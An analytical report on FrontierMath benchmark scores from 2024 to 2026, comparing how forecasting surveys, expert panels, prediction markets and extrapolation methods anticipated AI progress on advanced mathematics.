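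GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had nearly equal scores. Because scores give little idea of how a model works, Epoch AI also assessed Deep Think's mathematics more broadly. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the model used its knowledge better and more precisely, could help with research, and took a more conceptual approach to geometry, but it had limited creativity and problems with citations.

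At that point, the models had collectively solved many more problems than any one of them could solve in a single run. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the share of problems solved at least once, across all models and runs, at 57%. A later model could therefore have scored 57% just by solving those problems reliably, without solving any new ones. Both later records on the original set were below 57%.

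According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, or 118 of the 290 private problems. That was almost 12 percentage points higher than in October. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro raised the best score to 50% by solving 27 or 28 more problems.

The 87% figure appeared when Epoch AI released the corrected set on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI had changed 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another five. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of the models stayed similar but that all scores were higher, so part of the jump from 50% comes from the repaired problems rather than from better models.

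How long each level took depends partly on whose test counts:

- **25%:** OpenAI claimed it after 42 days. Epoch AI's own tests had confirmed a score above 25% by October 2025, about 11 months after launch.
- **50%:** GPT-5.4 Pro reached it in early 2026, some 14 to 17 months after launch. Its rounded results correspond to 145 or 146 correct answers out of 290, so it either landed exactly on the mark or passed it by one problem.
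- **80%:** Claude Fable 5's score on the corrected set was above this level on 12 June 2026, 19 months after launch.
- **90%:** No model had passed it when Epoch AI released the corrected set. Claude Fable 5 was about nine problems short.

Later models have probably passed 90% on Tiers 1–3. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives 97.6% for that model on Tier 4 but no score for Tiers 1–3. The Tier 4 score doesn't prove that the model passed 90% on the easier tiers, because a model can score lower on them than on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

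## How accurate was the 2025 forecasting survey?

The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 to be 40%, and the organisers later settled the question at 40.7%. But respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high.

### Who took part

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest recruited people mainly through X, its newsletter and its networks. Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, so some of their followers may have taken the survey too. Every question was optional, and 353 of the 421 respondents answered the one on FrontierMath.

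Most respondents were early in their careers, according to Epoch AI's analysis. Of all respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. A few were experienced forecasters. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, finished third on the survey's leaderboard, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly places near the top of forecasting contests, finished 14th.

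The respondents also expected AI to advance quickly. Half expected "High Level Machine Intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The term means AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

The respondents were not a representative sample of AI researchers or the public. If anything, one would expect such a group to overestimate progress, so the low forecasts from before o3 are more surprising.

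### What respondents knew and what would count

Respondents forecast the best performance on FrontierMath by 31 December 2025. The background notes initially listed 2% as the best score so far, shared by Gemini 1.5 Pro and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 1%, but Binksmith and colleagues told respondents to expect it to do significantly better with further trials. In a small test with repeated attempts, it had solved a few problems more reliably than the other models.

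After OpenAI's announcement, the organisers added o3 to the notes at 24%, with an asterisk to mark the score as unconfirmed. They used 24% instead of OpenAI's 25.2% because the survey limited the cost of an AI system's computing power to what people would be paid to do the same work equally well. The organisers did not know what OpenAI's test had cost, so they estimated o3's score within that limit using rough costs for the model and for human mathematicians.

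The other rules appear in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market on the same question. AI systems could use tools and scaffolding but could not have an unfair advantage over people, such as web access that the people lacked. The rules also excluded pass@N scores, because mathematicians normally have to commit to one answer. The organisers could adjust or reject a score if there was evidence that training on the problems had substantially raised it.

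Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard. Some of his colleagues competed under their own names.

### Before and after o3

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. These numbers are for the whole survey. If the 353 people who answered the FrontierMath question split in the same proportion, about 118 answered before the announcement and 235 after it.

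| Respondents | Approximate number | Median forecast | Compared with 40.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 118 | About 11% | About 30 points too low |
| After o3 | 235 | About 51% | About 10 points too high |
| All | 353 | 40% | 0.7 points too low |

The medians for the two groups are approximate because Epoch AI describes them only as "around 30%" too low and "around 10%" too high. The first figure must mean percentage points, because a forecast 30% lower than 40.7% in relative terms would be about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues reported that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the earlier group's median. The second figure is also more naturally read as percentage points. If it were relative, the later group's median would be about 45%.

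The median forecast of 11% implied that the best score would rise more than fivefold in 13 months. OpenAI claimed more than twice that score 20 days after the survey opened. By April 2025, o4-mini had also passed the earlier group's median, scoring 15–19% in Epoch AI's own tests.

Two inaccurate groups can together produce an accurate median. For example, suppose three people answer before the announcement and six after it, which is close to the real proportions.

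| Group | Forecasts (%) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5, 11, 25 | 11% |
| After | 30, 40, 48, 52, 60, 75 | 50% |
| All nine | 5, 11, 25, 30, **40**, 48, 52, 60, 75 | 40% |

The three early forecasts lower the overall median from 50% to 40%, which was a low forecast within the later group. Six early forecasts, spread in the same way, would lower it to 27.5%.

The same thing happened in the survey. Early respondents made up only a third of the total, so even if all of them had forecast less than 40%, at least a quarter of the later respondents must have done so too. The proportions of early and later respondents depended on when the survey opened and closed, when OpenAI announced o3 and how quickly people responded. If OpenAI had announced o3 a month later, the median would probably have been close to 11%.

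Someone who wanted the best forecast in January 2025 would have had good reason to ignore the answers from before the o3 announcement, and would have ended up with about 51%. The later respondents had nearly all the information available to the earlier ones, plus the o3 result. Combining forecasts often improves accuracy because people know different things and their mistakes partly cancel out, but that is a weak reason to include the earlier answers here.

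Answering later seems to have helped across the whole survey. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall and 8th among those who answered before o3, so the top 41 included 8 of the 138 early respondents (6%) and 33 of the 275 later ones (12%).

Cotra made her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before the announcement, and placed third overall. In her review of them for Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her ranking shows that a forecaster could miss the jump on one benchmark and still do well.

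### Why the later forecasts were too high

The organisers had no independent score for o3 to give respondents while the survey was open. They settled the question at the end of 2025 using the 40.7% score on Epoch AI's leaderboard. The rules had named AI Digest as the source for the result but did not say whether a developer's own score would count.

OpenAI measured the score that the later respondents started from, but Epoch AI measured the outcome. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was only 18.7%.

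The difference in testing could explain anything from half to all of the later group's error, depending on how respondents reasoned. If a respondent reached 51% by adding 27 points to 24%, the same gain from 18.7% would have given about 46% and halved the error. If they instead expected the score to roughly double, multiplying 18.7% by the same factor would have given about 40%, almost exactly the result.

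It does not excuse the earlier group, whose starting score of 2% came from Epoch AI, like the result.

Epoch AI also thinks that people overreacted slightly to o3. The model appeared to raise the best score by 23 points in a single day, which made it easy to expect more jumps of that size. In Epoch AI's own tests, the best score of 2025 was 22 points higher than o3's best, so the field took until the end of the year to add about as much as o3 had seemed to add in a day.

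### How wide the uncertainty ranges were

Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each forecast. For FrontierMath, 132 people gave a valid interval, and 101 of these intervals (76.5%) contained the result. That is about five fewer than expected if everyone had judged their uncertainty perfectly.

All 132 intervals were checked against the same score, so if that score had been 55%, a different share of them would have contained it.

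| Benchmark | Valid 80% intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

Overall, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, very close to the target. Respondents did worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where only 57.7% of the intervals contained the result.

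Fewer than four in ten of those who answered the FrontierMath question gave intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Wider intervals also raise coverage. An interval of 5% to 90% would have contained the result but been of little use to anyone planning for 2025.

If about a third of the FrontierMath intervals (44) came from before o3, at least 13 of those contained the result of 40.7%, because only 31 intervals missed it in total. The best score at the time was 2%, so those early respondents thought a score above 40% was possible within about a year, even if they did not expect it.

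### Did people who expect human-level AI sooner do better?

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher FrontierMath forecasts than those who expected it later. This link was not inevitable, because a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores bring human-level AI much closer. Epoch AI cites this sort of reason for why Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects human-level AI later than Lifland does.

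Neither forecasters with timelines of 2030 or earlier nor those with later timelines were clearly more accurate. Epoch AI compared the two groups' scores across all five benchmarks, where a higher score means better forecasts. Those with earlier timelines averaged −0.014 and those with later ones averaged +0.059, a tiny difference given that individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time.

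The comparison covers one year, and even the sceptics in the group mostly expected human-level AI by 2040. It gives little idea of how accurate forecasts would have been from people who expect it much later or never.

### The other four benchmarks

The survey included FrontierMath as one of five benchmarks that the organisers considered relevant to automating AI research. The table shows starting scores from before the o3 announcement, with the later score in brackets where the announcement changed it substantially.

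| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
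| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

The median forecast was furthest off on Cybench, where it was too low. Some respondents thought the tasks were hard, and others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. The organisers had also told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding those ten points to the median forecast would have halved the error. The actual result came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks (Anthropic left out one of the original 40).

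SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents noted that companies worked hard to improve their scores on this benchmark and that scores often climb quickly once models can do most of the tasks. The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, also overestimated the score. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted 85% for mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

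The starting score was a problem here too. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count that figure because it was the best of five attempts, and the rules allowed only one. The best score that counted at the end of December was 62%. As on FrontierMath, OpenAI had obtained its reported figure under more generous conditions than the organisers used to settle the question, so forecasts based on it would tend to be too high. Two cases are not much evidence, but the same announcement affected both.

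The median forecast for RE-Bench was very close to the result of 1.13. The benchmark gives 0 for the starting code and 1 for matching a strong reference solution, so scores above 1 are possible. The result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the maximum that the organisers' notes implied.

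The organisers first put the best OSWorld score at 66.3%, about six points above the median forecast, but later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the error. OSWorld's developers also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so respondents were partly forecasting scores on a version of the test that did not exist yet.

AI Futures Project suggested, while calling the inference naive, that because respondents were about right on benchmarks, their median date of 2030 for human-level AI might also be about right. The FrontierMath forecasts add little support for this. Their median was accurate, but it combined one group that expected much slower progress with another that expected faster progress, so it does not show that a shared view of AI development was correct. Models that do well on one of the five benchmarks also tend to do well on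 the others, so the benchmarks are not five separate tests of such a view.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with answers due by 25 January. This time the FrontierMath question was about the highest reported Tier 4 score at the end of 2026. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gives the rules.

The organisers planned to use an updated Tier 4 if Epoch AI released one "with comparable difficulty". Epoch AI released a corrected set in June 2026, but scores on it were higher, so Lifland will have to decide whether the difficulty is comparable. If he accepts both the set and GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6%, any forecast below 97.6% will be too low.

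He also has to apply the cost limit, using the method in the 2026 rules. Suppose a test has ten problems that would cost people $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 to solve, and an AI system solves four of them. The four cheapest problems would cost people $1,000 in total. For each of the six unsolved problems, the organisers add $400, the cost of the most expensive of those four, because people would also spend time on problems they failed to solve. The system's 40% score counts in full if its run cost no more than $3,400.

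This rule matters more as companies use more computing power on each problem. It also means the highest published score could differ from the survey's official result.

Cotra also published her own forecasts for 2026. For Tiers 1–3, she started by predicting a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. That corresponded to about 85% on Tiers 1–3, but she expected the actual score to be closer to 80% because progress usually slows as a benchmark approaches its maximum. Claude Fable 5 exceeded both figures in June with 87%, but on the corrected set. Cotra made her forecast with the original set in mind, and the best score on that set in early 2026 was 50%.

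### An expert panel's forecast for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, asked a very different group about FrontierMath: a panel of 339 experts who answer forecasting questions about once a month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The institute weights their answers so that the four groups count equally. It pays them about $167 per survey, and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each one.

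Between June and November 2025, panellists forecast the best score AI models would reach on Tiers 1–3 by 2030. The median expert expected 75%, and the median member of a separate public sample expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more, the level that Murphy and colleagues call saturation.

The starting score in that survey was 19%, so the median expert expected it to rise 56 points by 2030. By the end of 2025, the score had risen nearly 22 points.

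GPT-5.4 Pro then matched the public's median in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 passed the experts' median in June, though on the corrected set. The forecasts were for the best score reached by 2030, which cannot fall below the current best. If the corrected set counts, the experts' median was at least 12 points too low, with more than four years left.

AI Digest's post-o3 respondents made nearly the opposite mistake and were a few months too early. They expected a score of about 51% by the end of 2025, roughly what the institute's public sample expected by 2030.

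## What did prediction markets and Metaculus expect?

AI Digest's survey recorded each respondent's view once, but prediction markets and forecasting sites collect forecasts for months or years. Dated copies of their pages therefore show how expectations changed as new scores came in. Forecasts of the best score of 2025, which has an official result, were far too low before o3 and far too high just after it. By late October, traders' forecasts on one site were too low again. Whether forecasts about scores of 80% or more were accurate depends on whether the corrected set of June 2026 counts.

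The forecasts come from three sites. On Manifold, people trade with a play currency called mana, and on Polymarket they trade with real money. On Metaculus, people don't trade but enter forecasts, which the site combines into a community forecast.

### When would AI reach 80%?

In Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, traders spread their probability over the years in which a model might first reach 80%. Each cell below shows the probability for that year, followed by the running total, which is the probability of reaching 80% by the end of that year. The median, in bold, is the year in which the running total passes 50%.

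| Year | 15 December 2024 | 10 January 2025 | 12 July 2025 | 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.2 → 0.2% | 0.2 → 0.2% | 0.2 → 0.2% | 0.2 → 0.2% |
| 2025 | 5 → 5.2% | 19 → 19.2% | 16 → 16.2% | 1 → 1.2% |
| 2026 | 15 → 20.2% | **45 → 64.2%** | **41 → 57.2%** | 35 → 36.2% |
| 2027 | 22 → 42.2% | 16 → 80.2% | 26 → 83.2% | **36 → 72.2%** |
| 2028 | **27 → 69.2%** | 5 → 85.2% | 9 → 92.2% | 15 → 87.2% |
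| Later | 30.5 → 99.7% | 15.8 → 101% | 7.6 → 99.8% | 13.8 → 101% |
| Traders | 31 | 35 | 41 | 50 |

Five days before OpenAI announced o3, Manifold traders' median forecast for when AI would reach 80% on FrontierMath was 2028. Three weeks after the announcement, the median was 2026, and traders put 45% on that year alone. The January figures include an odd 13% on the option "2035", up from 2% in December. A trader had already complained about this label because it covers all the years from 2031 to 2035. Without that 13%, the probability of reaching 80% by the end of 2026 would have been about 73% instead of 64%.

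In July 2025, the median forecast on Manifold was still 2026. By February 2026, traders had moved it to 2027, although the best score had risen above 40% in the meantime.

Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected set on 12 June 2026. The market's rules allow any method except training on the test set, provided the model gets only one attempt per problem, but they do not cover revised problems. If the score counts, the right answer was 2026, and the median forecast was two years late before o3, correct in both 2025 copies and one year late in February 2026.

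Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* had even fewer traders, with six on 17 April 2025. Its prices then implied a 43% chance that AI would reach that score by the end of 2027 and a 65% chance by the end of 2028, so the median was 2028. The median was still 2028 on 7 February 2026, when the market had eight traders and a price of only 8% for 2026.

### The best score of 2025

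Metaculus copied the questions from AI Digest's survey and took forecasts on them throughout 2025. An early copy of Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows a median forecast of 14% for the year's best score, from five forecasters. That copy almost certainly dates from before the o3 announcement, since few people would have forecast 14% after OpenAI had claimed 25%.

By 22 February 2025, 15 forecasters on Metaculus had a median forecast of 65.7%. The eventual result of 40.7% was well below the middle half of the community forecast, which ran from 52% to 78.5%. These forecasters were more optimistic than the survey's post-o3 respondents, whose median was about 51%. One possible reason is that OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini after the survey had closed.

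The median later fell. It was 43.4% in a list of related questions in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, and the last estimate on Metaculus was 42.4%, from 22 forecasters, which was less than two points too high. That would have been impressive in spring 2025 but much less so in December, when most of the year's scores were known.

Manifold divided the same question into bands. The top band originally ran from 30% to 100%, and by 18 January 2025 traders gave it an 89% chance, so the market no longer separated most of the likely scores. A replacement market had finer bands. The table compares a version with cash prizes, which Manifold closed on 12 February 2025, with the play-money version on 29 October.

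| Best score of 2025 | 12 February 2025 (14 traders) | 29 October 2025 (113 traders) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| **40–45% (result: 40.7%)** | **12%** | **9%** |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

In February, traders gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50%, but in October they gave a 73% chance to a score below 40%. The October traders had eight more months of results, yet they gave the correct band a lower probability than the February traders had. The best score in Epoch AI's tests was 29% at the time, and traders put most of their money on a rise of less than six points in the last two months of the year, but the score rose by almost 12.

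Some of the spread in October reflected uncertainty about whose scores would count. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* had resolved Yes on 31 January 2025. According to a trader, the decision was based on the 32% that OpenAI reported for o3-mini, which scored 11% in Epoch AI's test. Another trader objected that a score achieved under special conditions could not be compared with other scores. He likened it to taking a school exam with unlimited time and keeping the best of ten attempts. The first trader replied that it was fair for OpenAI's system to make many attempts, as long as it chose its final answer without seeing the correct one.

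The earlier market would have resolved Yes under either rule, because the 40.7% from Epoch AI that settled the best-score question also exceeds 30%. Under Epoch AI's measurements, it would have resolved at least nine months later.

A more extreme Metaculus question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, drew far more forecasters (293) and resolved No. Forecasters listed a recent result of 49% as a reason to raise the probability, and a probable error rate of 10% and a ban on tools as reasons to lower it. Epoch AI's tests had no such ban, and every model can run Python in them.

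Manifold also had a small market on the harder problems, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. When it opened, the best score was 6.25%, or three problems out of 48. On 30 October 2025, its 11 traders gave a 50% chance to a best score between 10% and 20% by the end of the year, and a 28% chance to one between 20% and 30%.

### Would AI pass 85% before 2027?

Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* has the longest series of prices. It had 45 traders a week after FrontierMath launched and 112 in April 2026. Two more prices come from lists of related markets. The first list, in Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*, has no reliable date, but it contains the phrase "o3's December score" and shows the 30% market as still open, which places it between 20 December 2024 and 31 January 2025.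 The second, in Manifold's sister market, is from 11 April 2025.

The market runs until the end of 2026, so the table gives two Brier scores for each price, one for each possible outcome (lower is better).

| Copy | Price | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 15 November 2024 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Manifold, 30 November 2024 | 31% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Manifold, 16 December 2024 | 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
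| Manifold, weeks after o3 | 64% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Manifold, 11 April 2025 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Manifold, 17 September 2025 | 33% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Manifold, 24 November 2025 | 34% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Manifold, 19 April 2026 | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Claude Fable 5's 87% is above the threshold, but it may not count for the market. In December 2024, a trader asked what would happen if Epoch AI added harder problems, and suggested using the original benchmark and allowing only small corrections. The market's creator answered that only the original benchmark counts and did not mention corrections. In June 2026, Epoch AI changed or removed 128 problems in Tiers 1–3, more than two-fifths of the total, which is hard to call a small correction. But the corrected set is closer to what the benchmark was meant to measure. The market's creator has reserved the right to decide which results are valid.

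Neither outcome of this market would show that traders expected too little before o3, too much just after it and too little again by early 2026, though the prices seem to fit that pattern. If the market resolves Yes, the prices from early 2025 were the most accurate in the series, so traders did not overreact to o3. If it resolves No, the low prices before o3 and in 2026 were more accurate, and only the jump in between was a mistake. The full pattern appears only in the forecasts for the best score of 2025. Even there, only Manifold's forecasts were too low again at the end, because the final Metaculus median was slightly too high.

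After September 2025, the price rose by only two points, even though the best score went from 29% that autumn to 50% in early 2026. With less time left, models had to improve faster than before. In September 2025, a model needed about 56 more points in 15½ months, or 3.6 points a month. In April 2026, the best model needed 35 more points in just over eight months, or 4.2 points a month. Traders who considered only the original problems therefore had no strong reason to raise the price.

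Traders also allowed for errors in the benchmark, but their estimates were far too low. One used Epoch AI's early error rate of 5% and calculated that a model would need to solve about 90% of the sound problems to score 85%. Another later assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, which raises the requirement to 94%. A third asked where the 10% came from and knew of no audit that supported it. Epoch AI eventually addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

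Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, which allowed an extra year, attracted the most trading. Lists of related markets showed its price at 72% both in the weeks after o3 was announced and in April 2025. By 12 July 2025, it had fallen to 58%, with 230 traders and a volume of 220,000 mana. The rules allow unlimited computing power. If the corrected set counts, 72% was a better forecast than 58%.

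A separate market, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, used a lower threshold. Its price was 41% on 29 October 2025, 47% on 24 March 2026 and 45% on 19 April. The creator confirmed in February 2026 that only Tiers 1–3 count, not Tier 4. The rules again limit the market to the original benchmark.

### What did Polymarket traders expect?

Polymarket first offered a contract on whether an AI model would score at least 90% by the end of 2025. The contract drew $155,000 in trades, according to Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?* The best score that year was below 45%.

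The next contract, Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* (2025), opened on 12 November 2025. On 25 April 2026, Orrery's page of the same title, which tracks Polymarket prices, listed Yes shares at 17 cents. In May, they traded at 19 to 24 cents. According to the market summary on Polymarket at the time, the best score was about 52%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and reaching 90% would take unlikely leaps in reasoning within seven months.

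On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that GPT-5.5 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Polymarket's summary from a few days later. The price afterwards was about 23 cents, up from 17 in late April. Serious errors make a score of 90% harder to reach on the original set, but repairing the problems could make it easier. Traders may have had the repair in mind, although a six-cent change in such a small market could also be chance.

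Struct's page on the contract showed it still open on 12 June, with 189 traders. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected set that day, three points below the contract's 90% threshold. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4. The contract lists Epoch AI as the main source but refers only to the "FrontierMath Exam", without specifying the tiers or the version. Holders of Yes shares can therefore argue that Astra has met the condition, and holders of No shares can reply that Tier 4 contains only 43 of the 338 problems in Epoch AI's current set. A score of 90% on Tiers 1–3 by 31 December 2026 would remove most of the ambiguity.

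Polymarket wrote clearer rules for a group of contracts on OpenAI's models. The contracts use Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3 and have a deadline of 30 June 2026. Yes shares in Struct's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 50% on the FrontierMath* traded at 99.9 cents around March 2026, so buyers were almost certain that an OpenAI model had reached 50%. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% just met the threshold.

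The outcome of the 60% contract was much less certain. Orrery's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 60% on the FrontierMath* recorded a price drop from 71 cents to about 20 within hours around 23 April. The price then jumped from 19 to 43 cents overnight and was back at 24 by the next afternoon. The market had only about $2,200 in open orders, so a few modest trades could cause swings like these.

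The 70% contract was also still open on 12 June, according to Struct's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 70% on the FrontierMath*. Epoch AI corrected the problems that day, 18 days before the deadline, and scores rose across the board. An OpenAI model could therefore have passed 60% or 70% without getting better at mathematics, and the rules did not address that possibility.

### How reliable were the prices?

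A market price is most informative when many people have enough at stake to correct it. Most FrontierMath markets had between ten and a hundred traders, and their prices were sometimes inconsistent with each other.

In mid-December 2024, the yearly probabilities on Manifold implied a 20% chance that AI would reach 80% by the end of 2026. A day later, another market gave a 29% chance of exceeding 85% by the same date. Any score above 85% is also above 80%, so the second probability should not have been higher. A trader could have bought Yes on 80% for about 20 mana, Manifold's play money, and No on 85% for 71, spending about 91 in total. If both markets used the same scores, these bets would pay 200 mana for a final score between the two thresholds and 100 otherwise. But few people would bother, because the likely profit was about 9 mana after a two-year wait and a large purchase would have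 moved both prices.

In July 2025, traders saw an 83% chance that AI would reach 80% by the end of 2027 and a 58% chance that it would exceed 85%. These prices are logically consistent, but they imply an oddly high chance, about one in four, that the best score would fall between 80% and 85%. That is plausible if errors in the benchmark limit scores to that range, but the gap could also arise because the two markets had very different numbers of traders, 41 and 230.

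Individual traders could have a large influence. In November 2024, one of them placed an order for 25,000 mana of Yes at 30% in the market on exceeding 85% before 2027. The market's total volume was then about 14,000 mana. The order would keep the price from falling below 30% until other traders filled it or its owner withdrew it. The price was 31% on 30 November and 29% on 16 December, so the order had been filled or withdrawn by then.

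The price of 19 to 24 cents in Polymarket's real-money 90% contract from May 2026 largely reflected a disagreement between two accounts. In Struct's list of trades, one account bought about 4,000 No shares for roughly $3,100 within two days, and another bought about 3,900 Yes shares for roughly $900 over several days. Most of the remaining trades were worth a few dollars each.

Some traders also worked from old data. In early 2026, automated accounts on Manifold bet against a score above 85%, citing a best score of 29% from October 2025 and a "fundamental wall" at around 70%. Epoch AI had estimated only that repeated runs of the models available in October 2025 would together solve less than 70% of the problems, which put no limit on later models. The bets were small, between 20 and 150 mana, and probably had little effect on the price.

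The smallest markets were the least consistent. On 9 May 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will Al achieve 85% or higher score* had 11 traders and gave 2026 a probability of 17%. Three weeks earlier, the larger market, with 112 traders, had given almost the same event a 35% chance. The small market also gave a 4% chance that AI had reached 85% in 2025, although that year had ended more than four months earlier and its best score was 40.7%.

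## Did extrapolating from measured scores work better?

Epoch AI's staff had an advantage over survey respondents and most traders because they ran the tests and could see which problems each model solved. In 2025, they used three methods to forecast scores. Anson Ho reasoned from the difficulty tiers and expected more than 50% by the end of the year, which was too high. Greg Burnham counted the problems that at least one model had solved. His count gave a good idea of what later models would solve, but not of when. Epoch AI's report on AI in 2030 fitted a curve to past scores and projected 70% for the first half of 2026. That was much too high for the original problems, but the best score on the corrected set was above 70% by June.

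### Ho's forecast from the difficulty tiers

In May 2025, o4-mini had the best score in Epoch AI's tests, at 19%. Ho put the human level somewhere between 30% and 50%. In his article for Epoch AI, he thought it likely that AI models would "unambiguously exceed this threshold" by the end of the year. He later described this as expecting scores to clearly pass 50%. That would have required a rise of 31 points in about seven months. The best score rose almost 22 points and ended the year at 40.7%, in the middle of his human range.

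Looking back for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that even a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. With the November 2024 tier shares, a model that solved most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%. But Ho's own May 2025 article gave the newer shares, which lower the same estimate to 60% at most. Using the correct shares would have removed 15 of the 34 points of error.

One of the two mistakes Ho thinks he made was to treat the tiers as a clean boundary between problems that models can and cannot solve, even though models sometimes reach an answer without a full argument. That alone would make scores higher than the tiers suggest, but his forecast was too high because models also failed many of the easier problems. Tiers 1 and 2, the undergraduate and graduate problems, made up about 60% of the set, so the best model of 2025, which scored 40.7% overall, solved at most about 68%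 of them, even if it solved nothing in Tier 3.

He also changed his forecast too much after o3, as many survey respondents did. He had less excuse than they did, because by May Epoch AI had tested the released model and found that it scored only about 10%.

### What 32 runs of GPT-5 showed

Burnham's October 2025 study for Epoch AI starts from the idea that if a model solves a problem even once, a later model will probably solve it reliably. This works for FrontierMath because a lucky guess is very unlikely. On a multiple-choice test, a model would eventually get every question right by chance.

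Earlier research had suggested that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the number of runs would add the same number of points. GPT-5's first doubling added 5.4 points to a score of 29%. At that rate, GPT-5 would have solved the whole benchmark after about 13 doublings, or about 9,000 runs.

The gains shrank as the number of runs increased. The table shows the points added by each doubling for GPT-5, which Burnham ran 32 times, and for ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI ran 16 times. Values in italics are extrapolated from this pattern.

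| Runs | GPT-5, points gained | ChatGPT Agent, points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| 2 to 4 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 4 to 8 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 8 to 16 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 16 to 32 | 1.5 | *3* |
| 32 to 64 | *0.5* | *2* |
| 64 to 128 | *0* | *1* |
| Level reached | *About 47%* | *About 55%* |

For both models, each gain was about one point smaller than the one before. If that continued, GPT-5 would gain another half point and then stop at about 47%, which Burnham rounded to a cap "below 50%". ChatGPT Agent, which had solved 49% of the problems after 16 runs, would gain another six points.

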